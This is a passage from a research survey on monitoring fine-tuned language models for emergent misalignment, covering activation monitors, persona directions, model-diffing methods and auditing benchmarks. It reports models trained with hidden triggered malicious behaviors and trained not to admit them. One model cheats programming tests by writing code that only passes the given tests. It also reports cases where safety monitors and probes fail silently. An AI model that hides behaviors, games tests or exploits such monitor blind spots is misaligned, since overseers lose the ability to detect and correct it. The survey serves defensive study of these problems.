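The monitor correctly gave low predictions after safe training, despite the large drift. Across all the checkpoints in this experiment, it missed six of 96 dangerous ones and flagged two of 216 safe ones. All six misses had true rates between 6% and 8.4%, close to the threshold, but four of them were among Qwen's eight dangerous checkpoints.

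This is the best evidence that the readings reflect something about the content of the training data. It doesn't show which feature they reflect, because the two sets of stories came from different sources and may differ in style as well as in recklessness.

### Does the alarm come early?

In the main test, the monitor rarely gave early warning, although activations could in principle change before behavior does. In four of the 24 runs that became dangerous, the monitor raised its first alarm before the measured rate crossed 6%. The alarm came at the same checkpoint as the crossing in 16 runs and later in the other four. The average lead was 0.4 training steps, with checkpoints ten steps apart.

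All five false alarms came from runs that later became dangerous, so they could count as early warnings. None came from the 12 runs that stayed safe, but those were easy cases because they all used number sequences, which barely changed some of the models.

Detecting misalignment when it appears can still be useful, because the developer can go back to the previous checkpoint. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) saved a checkpoint every five steps while training models to write insecure code. On average, the models had learned 93% of the task before misalignment appeared. In five of the seven cases where it appeared, stopping training early avoided it and kept at least 90% of the task performance.

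A developer could get the same benefit by grading answers at every checkpoint, so the main reason to use the monitor is to reduce grading. That grading is fairly light, at 72 answers per checkpoint. Calibrating the monitor takes 12 runs per model, each graded at 13 checkpoints. The developer would have to monitor 12 more runs of the same length to save as much grading as calibration used, not counting the computing time for the calibration runs.

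### When the training setup changes

A monitor can save that much only if it still works when the next run is somewhat different. Nghiem and colleagues tested several such changes, with mixed results. The table gives the random forest's results at the original 6% threshold.

| Change | Dangerous checkpoints missed | Safe checkpoints flagged | Missed after adjustment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trait prompts reworded by GPT-4.1 | 8.8% | 2.0% | 4.6% with a new threshold |
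| Full fine-tuning instead of LoRA | 21.7% | 0% | 8.9% with a new threshold |
| New model, Phi-4 14B | 0% | 7.4% | 0% after recalibration |
| New model, Qwen2.5-14B | 100% | 0% | 16.4% after recalibration |

With full fine-tuning, gradient boosting missed 21.5%, about the same as the random forest. The AUROC stayed above 0.92, so the monitor still ranked checkpoints well, but its predictions were too low. Drift builds up over about 60 steps under LoRA but levels off within ten under full fine-tuning, so the same amount of drift corresponds to a different misalignment rate under each method. Lowering the threshold to 3.5% would have removed more than half of the misses, but the researchers found that value by looking at the test results. A developer would need graded checkpoints from full fine-tuning to find it.

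The results on the two 14-billion-parameter models show how hard it is to know in advance whether a monitor will transfer. The calibration data came from the four smaller models, one of which belongs to the same family as Qwen2.5-14B. Yet the random forest missed none of Phi-4's dangerous checkpoints and all 55 of Qwen2.5-14B's. Gradient boosting missed 94.5% of those 55, and ridge regression, the worst method in the main test, missed 34.5%.

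Longer training caused false alarms. Over 626 steps on ordinary instructions, the four models stayed safe but kept drifting, and an alarm based only on the dominant axis flagged about 69% of the checkpoints. Nghiem and colleagues replaced it with a classifier that also uses the number of training steps, and added a long harmless run to the calibration. The classifier caught every dangerous checkpoint in a long run on risky financial advice and flagged at most 2.8% of the safe ones on any model. The seven trait readings didn't help, and a comparable classifier that used them flagged 95% of the safe checkpoints on Llama.

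When the starting model was already misaligned, the monitor never raised an alarm at any threshold from 5% to 30%. This is expected, because the monitor measures change since the start of training, and a model that starts out misaligned can stay misaligned without changing. Recalibration didn't solve the problem, because the recalibrated monitor flagged every checkpoint, safe or not, at thresholds of 5%, 10% and 15%. Anyone who downloads a fine-tuned model of unknown origin and trains it further could face this problem.

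Several of these failures give no warning because they look like good results. On Qwen2.5-14B and on the misaligned starting models, the monitor classified every checkpoint as safe. The error rates from the main test were also measured on a set in which 46% of checkpoints were dangerous, far more than most developers would expect.

### Persona features and persona directions

*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI, 2025) used a sparse autoencoder with 2.1 million features to compare GPT-4o before and after fine-tuning. The researchers ranked the features by how much their activation increased in misaligned models, then steered with the top 1,000 to see which ones caused misaligned answers. The most effective feature was active on toxic speech by morally questionable characters, and they called it the "toxic persona" feature.

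Growth in this feature perfectly separated the misaligned models from the aligned ones, but this is less impressive because the researchers had picked the feature partly for growing in many of those same misaligned models. When they mixed good and bad training data, the feature was already much more active with 5% bad examples, though the misalignment score was still zero. Misalignment appeared only at 25% bad data for health advice and 75% for code.

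The OpenAI researchers see this as a possible early warning. But a monitor sensitive enough to flag the 5% models could also be raising a false alarm, since those models passed the behavioral test. The answer depends on whether they misbehave in ways too rare for the test to catch, which the experiment doesn't determine. The researchers also point out that their case was easy because they already knew what the misbehavior was, a grader could readily detect it, and the fine-tuning was brief.

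Later work on open models confirms that such features exist but makes them look harder to use. Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, repeated the comparison on four models. Features for jailbreak personas, sarcasm and manipulation grew in all of them, but the 200 features that grew most were mostly unrelated to alignment. They chose about 30 candidates per model by reading descriptions of the features, and 20% of these caused misalignment when used for steering. A feature's growth didn't correlate with how well steering with it worked.

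A persona direction can be computed as a difference of means, without searching through features. Nghiem and colleagues tested the difference between a model's mean activations while it writes evil responses and while it writes helpful ones. As the first table shows, this version missed few dangerous checkpoints but flagged a quarter of the safe ones. Other regressions on the same direction cut the false alarms to 8.4% but missed at least 14.7% of the dangerous checkpoints.

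Drake and Eberstadt (2026), in *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona*, found a case where the sign of the activation shift along the persona direction distinguished a more misaligned model from a less misaligned one. They trained Qwen2.5-32B on the same insecure code in two ways. LoRA at low ranks made 3.4% of answers misaligned and moved the activations toward the persona direction, with a cosine similarity of 0.17 at rank 1. Full fine-tuning made only 0.3% of answers misaligned and moved the activations slightly away from that direction (−0.10). Both similarities are small, so nearly all of the drift was in other directions.

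On the bad-advice datasets, by contrast, Nghiem and colleagues found that LoRA and full fine-tuning moved models in nearly the same direction (0.91 or higher). The difference may come from the data. Drake and Eberstadt argue that misalignment from insecure code, which never states a harmful intent, spreads to other topics only when the training method has limited capacity, while misalignment from openly harmful advice spreads regardless of capacity. If they are right, a monitor calibrated on one combination of data and method could mislead on another.

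Results also conflict on what the persona direction does. Drake and Eberstadt steered a model away from it during full fine-tuning on bad medical advice, and misalignment rose from about 24% to 50%. Steering in random directions didn't raise it. In *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026), removing a set of persona directions from Qwen2.5-14B's activations throughout training cut misalignment from 27.7% to zero.

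Removing a set of directions differs from pushing against one, and Nadaf's intervention also stopped the model from learning the narrow behavior it was being trained on. A model that hasn't learned to give bad advice has nothing to generalize, so the zero result is less surprising. Both experiments suggest that persona directions play some part in misalignment, but they don't support treating a low reading as proof that a model is safe.

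### Directions in other model families

*Actionable Activation Directions for Detecting and Mitigating Emergent Misalignment* (Syed, 2026) took a simpler approach with four models of one to three billion parameters, each from a different family. Syed fine-tuned them on insecure code and took the difference between the average last-layer activations of the fine-tuned and original versions. In every model, this direction separated the two versions with 99.6% accuracy.

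That task is much easier than a monitor's, because almost any fine-tuning changes activations. Syed therefore trained one of the models, Qwen2.5-1.5B, on secure code as a control. Accuracy fell to 50.0%, no better than guessing, and the effect size was 0.0.

The control supports the claim that the direction depends on content, but a difference of exactly zero is odd. In the matched sports experiment, harmless training shifted every model's activations, by up to 72% of the shift from dangerous training. A direction fitted to such a shift should separate the two versions at least slightly. The same result would occur if the secure-code adapter barely changed the model or wasn't active during the measurement. Someone should repeat the control on the other three models before relying on it.

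These experiments also tested a narrow behavior. Syed counted how often a model put code into answers to questions unrelated to code. The count rose from 4 of 115 to between 43 and 76. Subtracting the direction reduced it by 21 to 51, and random directions had much less effect in three of the four models.

Syed then translated each model's direction into the activation space of the others, using a linear map fitted on shared prompts. Some translated directions separated the original and fine-tuned versions well. Accuracy was 90% from Gemma to Ministral, but only 23% from Qwen to Gemma. Steering with six of the 12 translated directions reduced the unwanted code substantially, but in each case at least one control, a random or perpendicular direction, worked about as well. So there is no good evidence yet that a direction found in one family identifies the same thing in another.

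### Misalignment that depends on a trigger

Activations measured on neutral prompts can only show how the model behaves on neutral prompts. Su, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Character as a Latent Variable in Large Language Models*, trained models on 500 requests that included a trigger phrase and were paired with malicious answers, and on the same 500 requests without the trigger, paired with harmless answers. The models expressed the malicious trait strongly when the trigger was present and stayed close to normal when it wasn't.

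A monitor whose prompts never include the trigger would probably detect little of this, and a developer usually won't know the trigger. Nghiem and colleagues say their results don't cover deliberately hidden backdoors.

### Weights and gradients as warning signs

Some signals require no prompts because they are statistics of the weights or gradients that training already produces. The total size of the LoRA weight changes was nearly useless in the main comparison, missing half of the dangerous checkpoints. Measuring the size separately for each layer worked much better, with an AUROC of 0.937, about the same as the persona direction. Which layers change therefore provides some information that the total leaves out.

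Earlier research had suggested that misalignment sets in with a sudden turn in the path the weights take during training. Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *An Emergent Mirage*, looked for this turn while training Qwen2.5-14B on risky financial advice, then on safe advice, then on risky advice again. If $v_t$ is a LoRA weight vector at step $t$, they computed

$$\cos\big(v_{t+5}-v_t,\; v_{t-5}-v_t\big)$$

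which is −1 if the weights are moving in a straight line and +1 if they double back. There was one clear spike, at about step 200 of the first phase, but it didn't coincide with a change in misalignment. In later phases the measure went up and down repeatedly, whether the model was becoming more or less aligned. The size of the gradients was no better. It was lower during training on safe advice, and its only spike within a phase didn't mark the onset of misalignment either.

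Rao and colleagues also found that an apparent cure for misalignment depended on answer length. After the model was trained on 40 safe examples, further risky training no longer made it misaligned. But the safe answers were much longer than the risky ones, and when the researchers matched the lengths, the model could become misaligned again. Anyone calibrating a monitor on harmful and harmless datasets should check for differences like this, or the monitor may learn to detect the length of the training answers.

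Researchers can also compare gradients directly with a behavior, as in the training-data scores described earlier. Nadaf used the same difference in log-probability between a misaligned and an aligned answer (the margin) and adapted the score to Adam, a common optimizer. Adam's first step moves every weight by the same amount, in the direction $u = -\operatorname{sign}(\nabla L)$, where $L$ is the training loss. The score $R$ is therefore the dot product of $u$ with the margin's gradient.

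Across 75 groups of questions, $R$, computed before training, correlated with the actual change in the margin at 0.77 to 0.80, even after 375 steps. But $R$ mostly predicts which questions are easy to shift, and those questions shift under harmless training too. When Nadaf compared datasets, ordinary chat scored higher than insecure code (cosines of 0.0233 and 0.0192), and insecure code with its prompts and answers scrambled scored higher still (0.0316).

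Nadaf found that insecure code scored slightly higher than the same code presented as teaching material. But 1.8% to 5.2% of answers were graded as misaligned after training on the insecure code, compared with 4.5% to 8.0% after training on the teaching version, the reverse of the usual result.

*What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) reports that the original model's activations on a test question could predict how well aligned the fine-tuned model's answer would be. These activations could help a developer choose which questions to ask a fine-tuned model, since some questions are much more likely than others to reveal misalignment.

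## Do activation readings tell more than the text does?

Most of the comparisons for the misalignment monitor are between internal signals. But a developer could also have a capable language model read the training data, the edited model's answers and its next-token probabilities. Activation readings are therefore useful only if they add to what that language model would conclude, or lead to the same conclusion with less work.

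### The Activation Difference Lens

Some of the best evidence for reading activations comes from Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*. They found that a fine-tuned model's activations on unrelated text often reveal the subject of its training. Their method, the Activation Difference Lens, compares the fine-tuned model with the original:

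1. Run both models on 10,000 ordinary texts and keep the middle-layer activations for the first five tokens.
2. Subtract the original model's activation from the fine-tuned model's, and average the result over the texts, separately for each of the five positions.
3. Decode each average into tokens.
4. Add a scaled copy of the average to the fine-tuned model's activations while it answers 20 everyday requests, and read the answers.

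The average at position $j$ is

$$\bar\delta_j = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\big(h^{\text{ft}}_{j}(x_i) - h^{\text{base}}_{j}(x_i)\big)$$

The decoding step used the logit lens and a stronger method called Patchscope. Patchscope inserts the vector into the model's activations on a prompt that shows a few words, each repeated once. The model then tends to continue with a word that fits the vector. For a model that had acquired a preference for cats through subliminal learning, the top tokens included "cat", "tiger" and "kitty". For one trained on risky financial advice, they included "stocks" and "investments".

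The first three steps are a checkpoint reading and need no sampled answers, although a language model helps choose the scale of the vector for Patchscope. The fourth step samples text, and a grader looks for the strongest steering that leaves the answers coherent.

Minder and colleagues tested the method on 33 fine-tuned models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. Twenty had learned false facts from synthetic documents, six had emergent misalignment, six played a game in which they hid a secret word, and one was the cat lover. An agent based on GPT-5 tried to work out the purpose of the fine-tuning from the decoded tokens and the steered answers. It could also ask both models a limited number of questions. Other agents got ordinary answers to the same 20 requests instead. A grader scored each conclusion from 1 to 5, and the table shows the share of models on which each agent reached a given score.

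| Agent | Broad purpose (2 or more) | Much of the detail (4 or more) |
|---|---|---|
| With the lens, five questions | 91% | 30% |
| With the lens, no questions | 82% | 24% |
| Chat only, 50 questions | 39% | 1% |

The agent with the lens identified the broad purpose more than twice as often, using a tenth as many questions. The agent in the middle row also saw the steered answers, so its result doesn't come from decoding alone.

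### Subject and behavior

Identifying the purpose of fine-tuning is different from predicting what the model will do. For the false-fact models, a score of 2 required only naming the topic, such as cake baking. For the misaligned models, it required either naming the topic, such as medicine, or noticing that the advice was bad. No score depended on predicting how often a model would give harmful answers. A developer who sees "stocks" and "investments" knows what to test, but a model trained on sound financial advice might well produce the same words. Without asking any questions, the agent reliably noticed something wrong in three of the six misaligned models. By contrast, the trait-space monitor estimates the rate of misaligned answers but can't identify a subject that nobody thought to look for.

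The trace also depends on how narrow the training is. Minder and colleagues suspected the trace was a form of overfitting. If every training document is about cakes, a model can improve its predictions by keeping the idea of cakes active all the time. To test this, they replaced the activation's component along $\bar\delta$ with the original model's value. All three models tested then got worse at predicting their fine-tuning documents, and two got better at predicting ordinary text.

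Mixing ordinary text into the training data removed most of the trace. With 40,000 synthetic documents, adding 4,000 ordinary texts weakened it considerably. With equal amounts of each, the agents no longer averaged a score above 2. Mixing also made Llama-3.2-1B learn the false facts less well, but this effect was much smaller in the other two models. A model can therefore learn most of what is in its training documents with little trace visible through the lens. Broad training of the kind that turns a raw model into a chat assistant left little or no trace. Finding no trace is thus weak evidence that fine-tuning changed nothing important, especially when the training data was varied.

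### Comparing outputs instead

The lens did much better than agents that could only chat, but chatting is a rather weak way to use text. In *Diff Mining* (Kocher, West and colleagues, 2026), the comparison uses the models' output logits and no internal activations. For a text $x$ and a possible next token $v$, the method computes

$$\Delta^v(x) = \ell^v_{\text{ft}}(x) - \ell^v_{\text{base}}(x)$$

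where $\ell$ is the logit. At each position it records the 100 or so tokens whose logits rose most, then lists the tokens that appear most often in these records. About 1,000 ordinary texts of 30 tokens each are enough. The method doesn't sample any answers, though it does need the logits for the whole vocabulary, which commercial services rarely provide.

Diff Mining found more relevant tokens than the Activation Difference Lens at every mixture of fine-tuning data and ordinary text, up to two parts ordinary text to one part fine-tuning data. Agents given Diff Mining's token lists also scored higher at every mixture. Minder, Dumas and West worked on both methods, so the comparison was probably fair to the lens.

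Kocher and colleagues also tried the method on a model that other researchers had trained to hold 52 false beliefs about what AI graders reward, and then to hide them. The resulting tokens pointed to at least a third of these beliefs, but this method, too, identifies subjects better than behavior. The token "chocolate" matched a belief that graders prefer recipes that contain chocolate. "Kotlin", the name of a programming language, matched a belief that graders penalize one feature of that language, but the token doesn't show which feature or whether graders like it.

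*Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin, 2026), an independent comparison, came to a similar conclusion about outputs. It scored several methods on the same models with backdoors, which are hidden behaviors that appear only when a prompt contains a trigger. On ordinary backdoors, comparing output probabilities worked as well as any other method tested. That method and the Activation Difference Lens both depend on the backdoor leaving some trace on text without the trigger. Petrowitsch and colleagues also trained control models on the same prompts with normal answers. The controls produced two of the results that had looked like detections, which showed that those results were not detections.

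Another method is to have a language model read pairs of answers and describe how they differ. In *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing*, Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues (2026) compared this with a method based on a sparse autoencoder. The autoencoder used the activations of a separate model that read the answers, so both methods worked from text. They did about equally well on 500 new prompts. On a model with emergent misalignment, both detected the harmful advice, but only the language model detected that the average answer length had fallen from 496 tokens to 68.

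Neither method worked on a model that had learned to assume its users were women. The assumption never showed in the answers Kempf and colleagues collected, but they suggest that access to the model's internals might have revealed it.

### Do activation tools help an auditor?

The largest test of such tools is *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026). It consists of 56 models, each trained to have one of 14 hidden behaviors and not to admit it. An agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5 investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools and succeeded if any of its ten final guesses was right.

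With chat alone, the agent succeeded 35.5% of the time. The best tool raised this to 58.0%. It has a second language model write varied openings, which the target continues as raw text without the chat format. Two similar tools reached 53.2% and 51.6%. Tools that read or steer activations helped on some of the models trained on synthetic documents, raising the average from 40.2% to 46.9%. They made little difference on models trained on example conversations. On the models with the strongest training against confessing, they lowered the agent's success rate by almost four percentage points compared with chat alone.

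These results suggest that the chat-only agents in Minder and colleagues' study were a weak baseline. Most of the study's test models had learned from synthetic documents, and raw text completion revealed the hidden behavior in 86.6% of runs on one group of such models in AuditBench. The two percentages measure different things, but an agent with better ways of sampling text would probably have narrowed the gap.

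An activation tool can also produce relevant evidence that the agent fails to use. One model cheated on impossible programming problems by writing code that only passed the given tests. A sparse autoencoder found features for the format of competitive programming problems, a good clue, but the agents asked generic questions about puzzles and code and missed the cheating. Sheshadri and colleagues point out that checking a hypothesis against evidence is much easier than coming up with the right one.

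### Predicting the effect of a prompt edit

In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) tested prediction more directly. Their system, CHIVE, looks for unexpected behavior in a model's answers to real users, then edits the prompt to find the cause. In one case, Gemma-3-27B gave the range of a short function called `randomNum` as 2 to 9, when it was actually 2 to 11. The mistake appeared in 26 of 30 answers, and in one of 30 after CHIVE renamed the function's parameters from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b".

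Each experiment of this kind shows whether an edit changes how often the behavior occurs, so it gives a question with a known answer. The answer is yes if the rate moved by at least 50 percentage points and no if it moved by at most 15. The researchers left out cases in between.

They then gave the questions to language models that could read the original prompt and answer but couldn't run the edit. Some of these predictors could also use one of three tools up to five times:

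- An activation oracle is a model trained to answer questions about activations.
- A natural-language autoencoder writes a description of an activation.
- A sparse autoencoder lists the most active features, each with a short label.

The table gives the AUROC on 1,294 questions about Gemma-3-27B.

| Predictor | Transcript only | With activation oracle | With natural-language autoencoder | With sparse autoencoder |
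|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.814 | 0.810 | 0.808 | 0.812 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.819 | 0.810 | 0.812 | 0.809 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.793 | 0.784 | 0.654 | 0.746 |

No tool improved on reading the transcript, and two of them made Gemini's predictions clearly worse. The result was the same for a second target model, Qwen3-8B. It also held when the predictors could make more calls or read more tokens, and after another language model optimized each tool's instructions overnight.

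The descriptions usually mentioned both the prompt feature and the behavior, but almost never the connection between them. The natural-language autoencoder's output included an explicit causal link in three of the 479 cases where the edit mattered. Vaguer hints appeared in 47% of cases where the edit mattered and 30% of cases where it didn't, but the transcript mostly contained the same information. Adding the hints to the transcript-based prediction raised the AUROC by 0.001.

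Some descriptions misled the predictor. In one test, a user asked what goals people set on the streaming site Twitch, and Gemma looked up a channel called "xqc", a name it had copied from a default setting elsewhere in the prompt. The autoencoder's descriptions were about famous streamers, and xqc is one, so the predictor wrongly concluded that changing the default wouldn't matter. The predictor without the tool got this test right.

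### Does the result apply to model edits?

CHIVE edits prompts, not the model, so it doesn't test whether activations can predict the effects of fine-tuning, ablation or steering. Karvonen and colleagues also acknowledge that it is a proxy for the situations in which developers use these tools. Anyone who can sample from the model can run the edited prompt and see what changes, whereas developers turn to activations when nothing else can settle a question, such as whether a model represented a prompt as a possible test without revealing this in its output.

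They see several reasons to expect the result to carry over. Like the real questions, these are about what caused some odd behavior. If the tools don't help with simple causes that anyone can check, they are less likely to help with complicated ones. Many of the edits also depend on how the model interprets its input, which activations should reflect. And claims about what a model "believed" often imply a prediction. Learning that a model thought it had permission to bypass a restriction is reassuring only if the model would have left the restriction alone without that belief.

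The tests also have limits. In a summary for Anthropic's Alignment Science blog, Karvonen and colleagues note that most behaviors CHIVE found were simple mistakes or odd choices in stories. A more sophisticated behavior, such as writing code to fool a grader, may have a clearer representation inside the model. Investigators also tend to focus on unusually specific tool outputs, which may be more informative than the average one. The tests excluded methods that intervene on activations, because those come close to running the experiment itself. The researchers conclude that causal claims based on these tools are only suggestive evidence, and that investigators should report separately what a reader could have learned from the transcript.

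Narrow fine-tuning can put something into a model's activations that has no source in the prompt, and a tool can flag it for that reason alone. *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) applied one of the three kinds of tool from the CHIVE study to the difference between an original model and a version trained to hide a secret word. The descriptions contained the word for most of the models tested. In CHIVE, by contrast, the cause is already in the prompt, and the difficulty is working out which part of the prompt it is. A developer who has fine-tuned a model on one subject is in the first situation, while one who has trained it broadly is probably closer to the second.

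### Which prompts bring back a suppressed behavior?

Activations did better than text in a study of *inoculation prompting*, a way to limit emergent misalignment. The developer adds an instruction such as "You are a malicious, evil assistant" to every harmful training example, then leaves it out when using the model. The model learns to misbehave mainly when the instruction is there. But other prompts can bring the behavior back, which researchers call *conditional misalignment*, including harmless-looking ones such as "You write secure code".

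In *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting*, Kwon, Mammeri and colleagues (2026) looked for a way to tell which prompts would re-elicit misaligned answers. They trained two sizes of Qwen2.5 on five sets of harmful advice with the evil-assistant instruction. The smaller model gave misaligned answers 1.2% of the time without a system prompt and 48.1% of the time with the original instruction.

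They then tried 18 system prompts. For each prompt $t$, they took the activation at the last token before the answer, averaged over a set of questions $q$, and measured how similar it was to the average activation $\mu$ on the training examples:

$$a_t = \frac{1}{|Q|}\sum_{q\in Q}\cos\big(h(q,t),\,\mu\big)$$

They measured behavior on a separate set of questions. In a second experiment, they trained models to answer in capital letters under an instruction to always use capitals, and tried 20 prompts. As the text-based alternative, they used a standard text-embedding model to measure how similar each prompt was to the training instruction. The table shows each measure's rank correlation with how strongly the prompts brought the behavior back.

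| Behavior and model | Activation similarity | Text similarity |
|---|---|---|
| Misalignment, 7B | 0.89 | 0.67 |
| Misalignment, 14B | 0.77 | 0.51 |
| Capital letters, 7B | 0.90 | −0.24 |
| Capital letters, 14B | 0.92 | −0.19 |

The negative correlations are probably due in part to prompts such as "Do not write in uppercase", which has the same topic as the training instruction but the opposite meaning. A prompt like "Write like a royal herald" has the reverse problem, because it may well suggest capitals without mentioning them.

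This evidence is about an edited model and concerns a weakness of monitors that use only neutral prompts. A developer could rank a long list of prompts by activation similarity and sample answers only for those at the top. But someone still has to think of the prompts, and the method requires the training examples as a reference. Kwon and colleagues picked the layer with the highest correlation for each model and behavior. This can inflate the results, although one of their captions describes the prompts used for this choice as held out. The evidence is correlational and comes from one model family.

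The result doesn't contradict CHIVE, because the two studies used very different text-based baselines. An embedding similarity measures whether two prompts are about the same thing, while Claude Opus 4.8, in the CHIVE study, could reason about what a prompt would lead a model to do. A language model that was told about the evil-assistant instruction would surely rank "You give bad advice" above "You give good advice", and might guess that heralds use capitals. Until someone compares activations with the predictions of such a model, the study shows only that activations predict better than word overlap and topical similarity do.

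### Models that describe their own changes

Researchers can also train a fine-tuned model to report how it has changed, instead of interpreting its activations from outside. For *Introspecting Alignment Shifts Beyond Behaviors Implanted Through Fine-Tuning*, Yoshida, Gomezjurado Gonzalez and colleagues (2026) collected 213 fine-tuned versions of Qwen3-14B and Gemma-3-12B from a public website. These models had been trained for many purposes, and any loss of safety could be a side effect, whereas most earlier work had used models with deliberately implanted behaviors.

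To find out what had changed, they ran 1,523 harmful requests in 13 categories through each model, and a judge scored each answer from 1 to 5 for harmful compliance. If $e_c$ is the average score in category $c$, the shift is

$$\Delta e_c = e_c(\text{fine-tuned}) - e_c(\text{original})$$

They then trained an *introspection adapter*, a small add-on that works with any fine-tuned version of the same original model. With the adapter, the model answers questions such as how its safety has shifted for requests about weapons. Their version, DAIA, receives two separate inputs at each layer: the output of the original weights and the change that fine-tuning adds to it. The standard version has no direct access to that change.

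The table shows the average of accuracy and a score that weights rare and common labels equally, taken across both original models. The labels were safer, unchanged and riskier, and a finer set also separated slight shifts from substantial ones.

| Test | Most common label | Probe | Standard adapter | DAIA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New models, familiar categories | 39.5 | 48.5 | 51.9 | 52.1 |
| Familiar models, new categories | 30.4 | 54.1 | 49.4 | 52.3 |
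| New models, new categories | 33.7 | 36.8 | 35.3 | 41.3 |

Fine-tuned models without an adapter scored between 12.9 and 14.9, well below random guessing. With DAIA, they beat guessing, but only slightly in the hardest test. For new Gemma models and new categories, DAIA got the direction of the shift right 51.9% of the time, compared with 51.0% for always giving the most common label. A probe on the same models' activations did better than DAIA when the models were familiar. Yoshida and colleagues accept that these classifications don't show a clear practical advantage.

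Unlike a probe, an adapter can write a report on what changed. A judge compared these reports with summaries of the models' real answers and rated them better than reports from models without an adapter. But nobody compared them with reports from a language model that had read either a description of the fine-tuning data or a dozen answers from the fine-tuned model. Writing a report also requires generating text, though much less than a full safety test does. The adapter saves work only after someone has graded enough models to train it.

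To test whether a model has special access to its own workings, Karvonen and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B to predict the effects of prompt edits on themselves and on each other. If a model could draw on private information, it should predict its own behavior better than the other model could after the same training, but neither did. Both models approached or matched Claude Opus 4.8, which had only read the transcripts.

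Yoshida and colleagues have some evidence that their adapter uses internal changes. When they swapped the fine-tuning contribution from one model into another, DAIA's verdict tended to shift toward its verdict for the first model. The effect was smaller in the standard adapter and sometimes went the wrong way. They ran this test on ten pairs of models that had answered every version of the question correctly, so it shows how DAIA works when it succeeds.

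### What a new method should have to beat

The right baseline for an activation method depends on when the prediction is made. Before fine-tuning, it is the text-based regression from *Alignment Forecasting*. After an edit, one strong baseline compares the output probabilities of the original and edited models on the same texts. Another is a language model that reads sampled answers from both. It should get as much computing time as the activation method uses, including calibration. For predictions about particular prompts, the baseline should be given information about how the developer trained the model and be able to reason about each prompt.

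A new method should also be tested on whether it can distinguish a harmful edit from a harmless one on the same subject, as the misalignment monitor was with the extreme-sports stories. Some of the test models should have ordinary text mixed into their training data.

Activation readings are most likely to outperform these alternatives when a change rarely shows in the output. Kempf and colleagues' model with the hidden assumption about its users is a good test case, because its answers to ordinary prompts did not reveal the assumption. The test should also include prompts where the assumption does affect the answer, so that there is some behavior to predict.

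## When do internal signals and behavior come apart?

Calibrating a probe, a direction or a threshold takes labeled examples and often graded answers, so a developer would like to do it once, on the original model, and reuse the result after later edits. That works only if the signal and the behavior still change together. An edit can change one without the other, and the usual measures of a probe's accuracy may not reveal the mismatch.

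### A harm probe on models that have stopped refusing

In *Refusal Localizes, the Damage Relocates*, Lee and colleagues trained probes on six safety-trained models to separate 200 harmful prompts from 200 benign ones, using the activation at the prompt's last token at four depths. They then fine-tuned each model three times on 100 harmful requests with harmful answers, and applied the original probes unchanged. This kind of training cut refusals of harmful requests from over 90% to at most 6%.

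The probes still ranked the prompts well. Their AUROC was between 0.750 and 0.995 across the 72 combinations of model, depth and training run, and in 67 of them it was higher than that of a classifier based only on the words in the prompt. The models were complying with nearly everything, but a developer who looked only at these figures might think their safety training had survived.

In this case, the behavior changed but the ranking did not. The probe measures whether a model's activations distinguish harmful prompts from benign ones. Refusing is a further step, and fine-tuning can remove it without removing that distinction. As noted earlier, base models without any safety training separate the same prompts almost as well. Comparing against a base model also exposes the problem, because a high score can't be evidence that a model will refuse if the probe works equally well in a model that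 was never trained to refuse.

### Ranking against threshold

The probes had also become much worse at classifying prompts. At the thresholds set on the original models, their accuracy ranged from 0.500, the level expected from guessing, to 0.950. It was at most 0.60 in 49 of the 72 cases.

A signal can have a high AUROC even when its threshold is useless. Suppose harmful prompts score +4, benign ones score −4, and the threshold is zero. If fine-tuning then lowers every score by 5, harmful prompts still score higher than benign ones, so the AUROC is unchanged, but every score is now below the threshold.

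| | Harmful prompts | Benign prompts | AUROC | Accuracy at the old threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | +4 | −4 | 1 | 100% |
| After | −1 | −9 | 1 | 50% |

The probe now classifies every prompt as benign, even though every harmful prompt still scores higher than every benign one. Adding the same constant to every score never changes the AUROC, but it can raise the false negative rate to as much as 100%.

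Lee and colleagues' results fit this explanation. Accuracy at the old threshold tended to be lower the further the average score had moved (a rank correlation of −0.80). In a second test, with twice as many harmful prompts as benign ones, some of the probes on OLMo-2-7B and Tulu-3-8B had an accuracy of 0.33 or 0.34, about the same as the 0.33 they would get by calling every prompt benign.

A developer can repair the probe using only benign prompts. In the example, a developer who saw benign prompts scoring −9 could move the threshold to −8 and catch every harmful prompt again. In practice, the scores of benign and harmful prompts overlap more. Lee and colleagues reset the threshold on Llama-3.1-8B so that it flagged 5% of a set of benign prompts, then tested it on new prompts. Average accuracy over the two classes rose from 0.602 to 0.713. But in an earlier test on the same model, resetting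 the threshold lowered accuracy in four of 12 cases, since the threshold that flags 5% of benign prompts isn't necessarily the most accurate one. Even when a repaired probe recognizes harmful requests, the model still complies with them.

Ordinary updates also shift thresholds, so a shifted threshold isn't a sign of lost refusals either. In *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, Shire and Kim (2026) set probes to flag 1% of benign prompts, then replaced the model with a publicly released successor. The false positive rate at least doubled in 10 of 18 comparisons and fell by at least half in one. In the worst case, it rose from 1.01% to 15.12%. The AUROC never changed by more than 0.0058.

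A fairly small shift in scores can push many more benign prompts over a fixed threshold. If benign scores follow a bell curve, a threshold that flags 1% of them lies about 2.3 standard deviations above their average. Raising every score by 1.3 standard deviations leaves the threshold only 1.0 above the new average, so about 15% of benign prompts exceed it.

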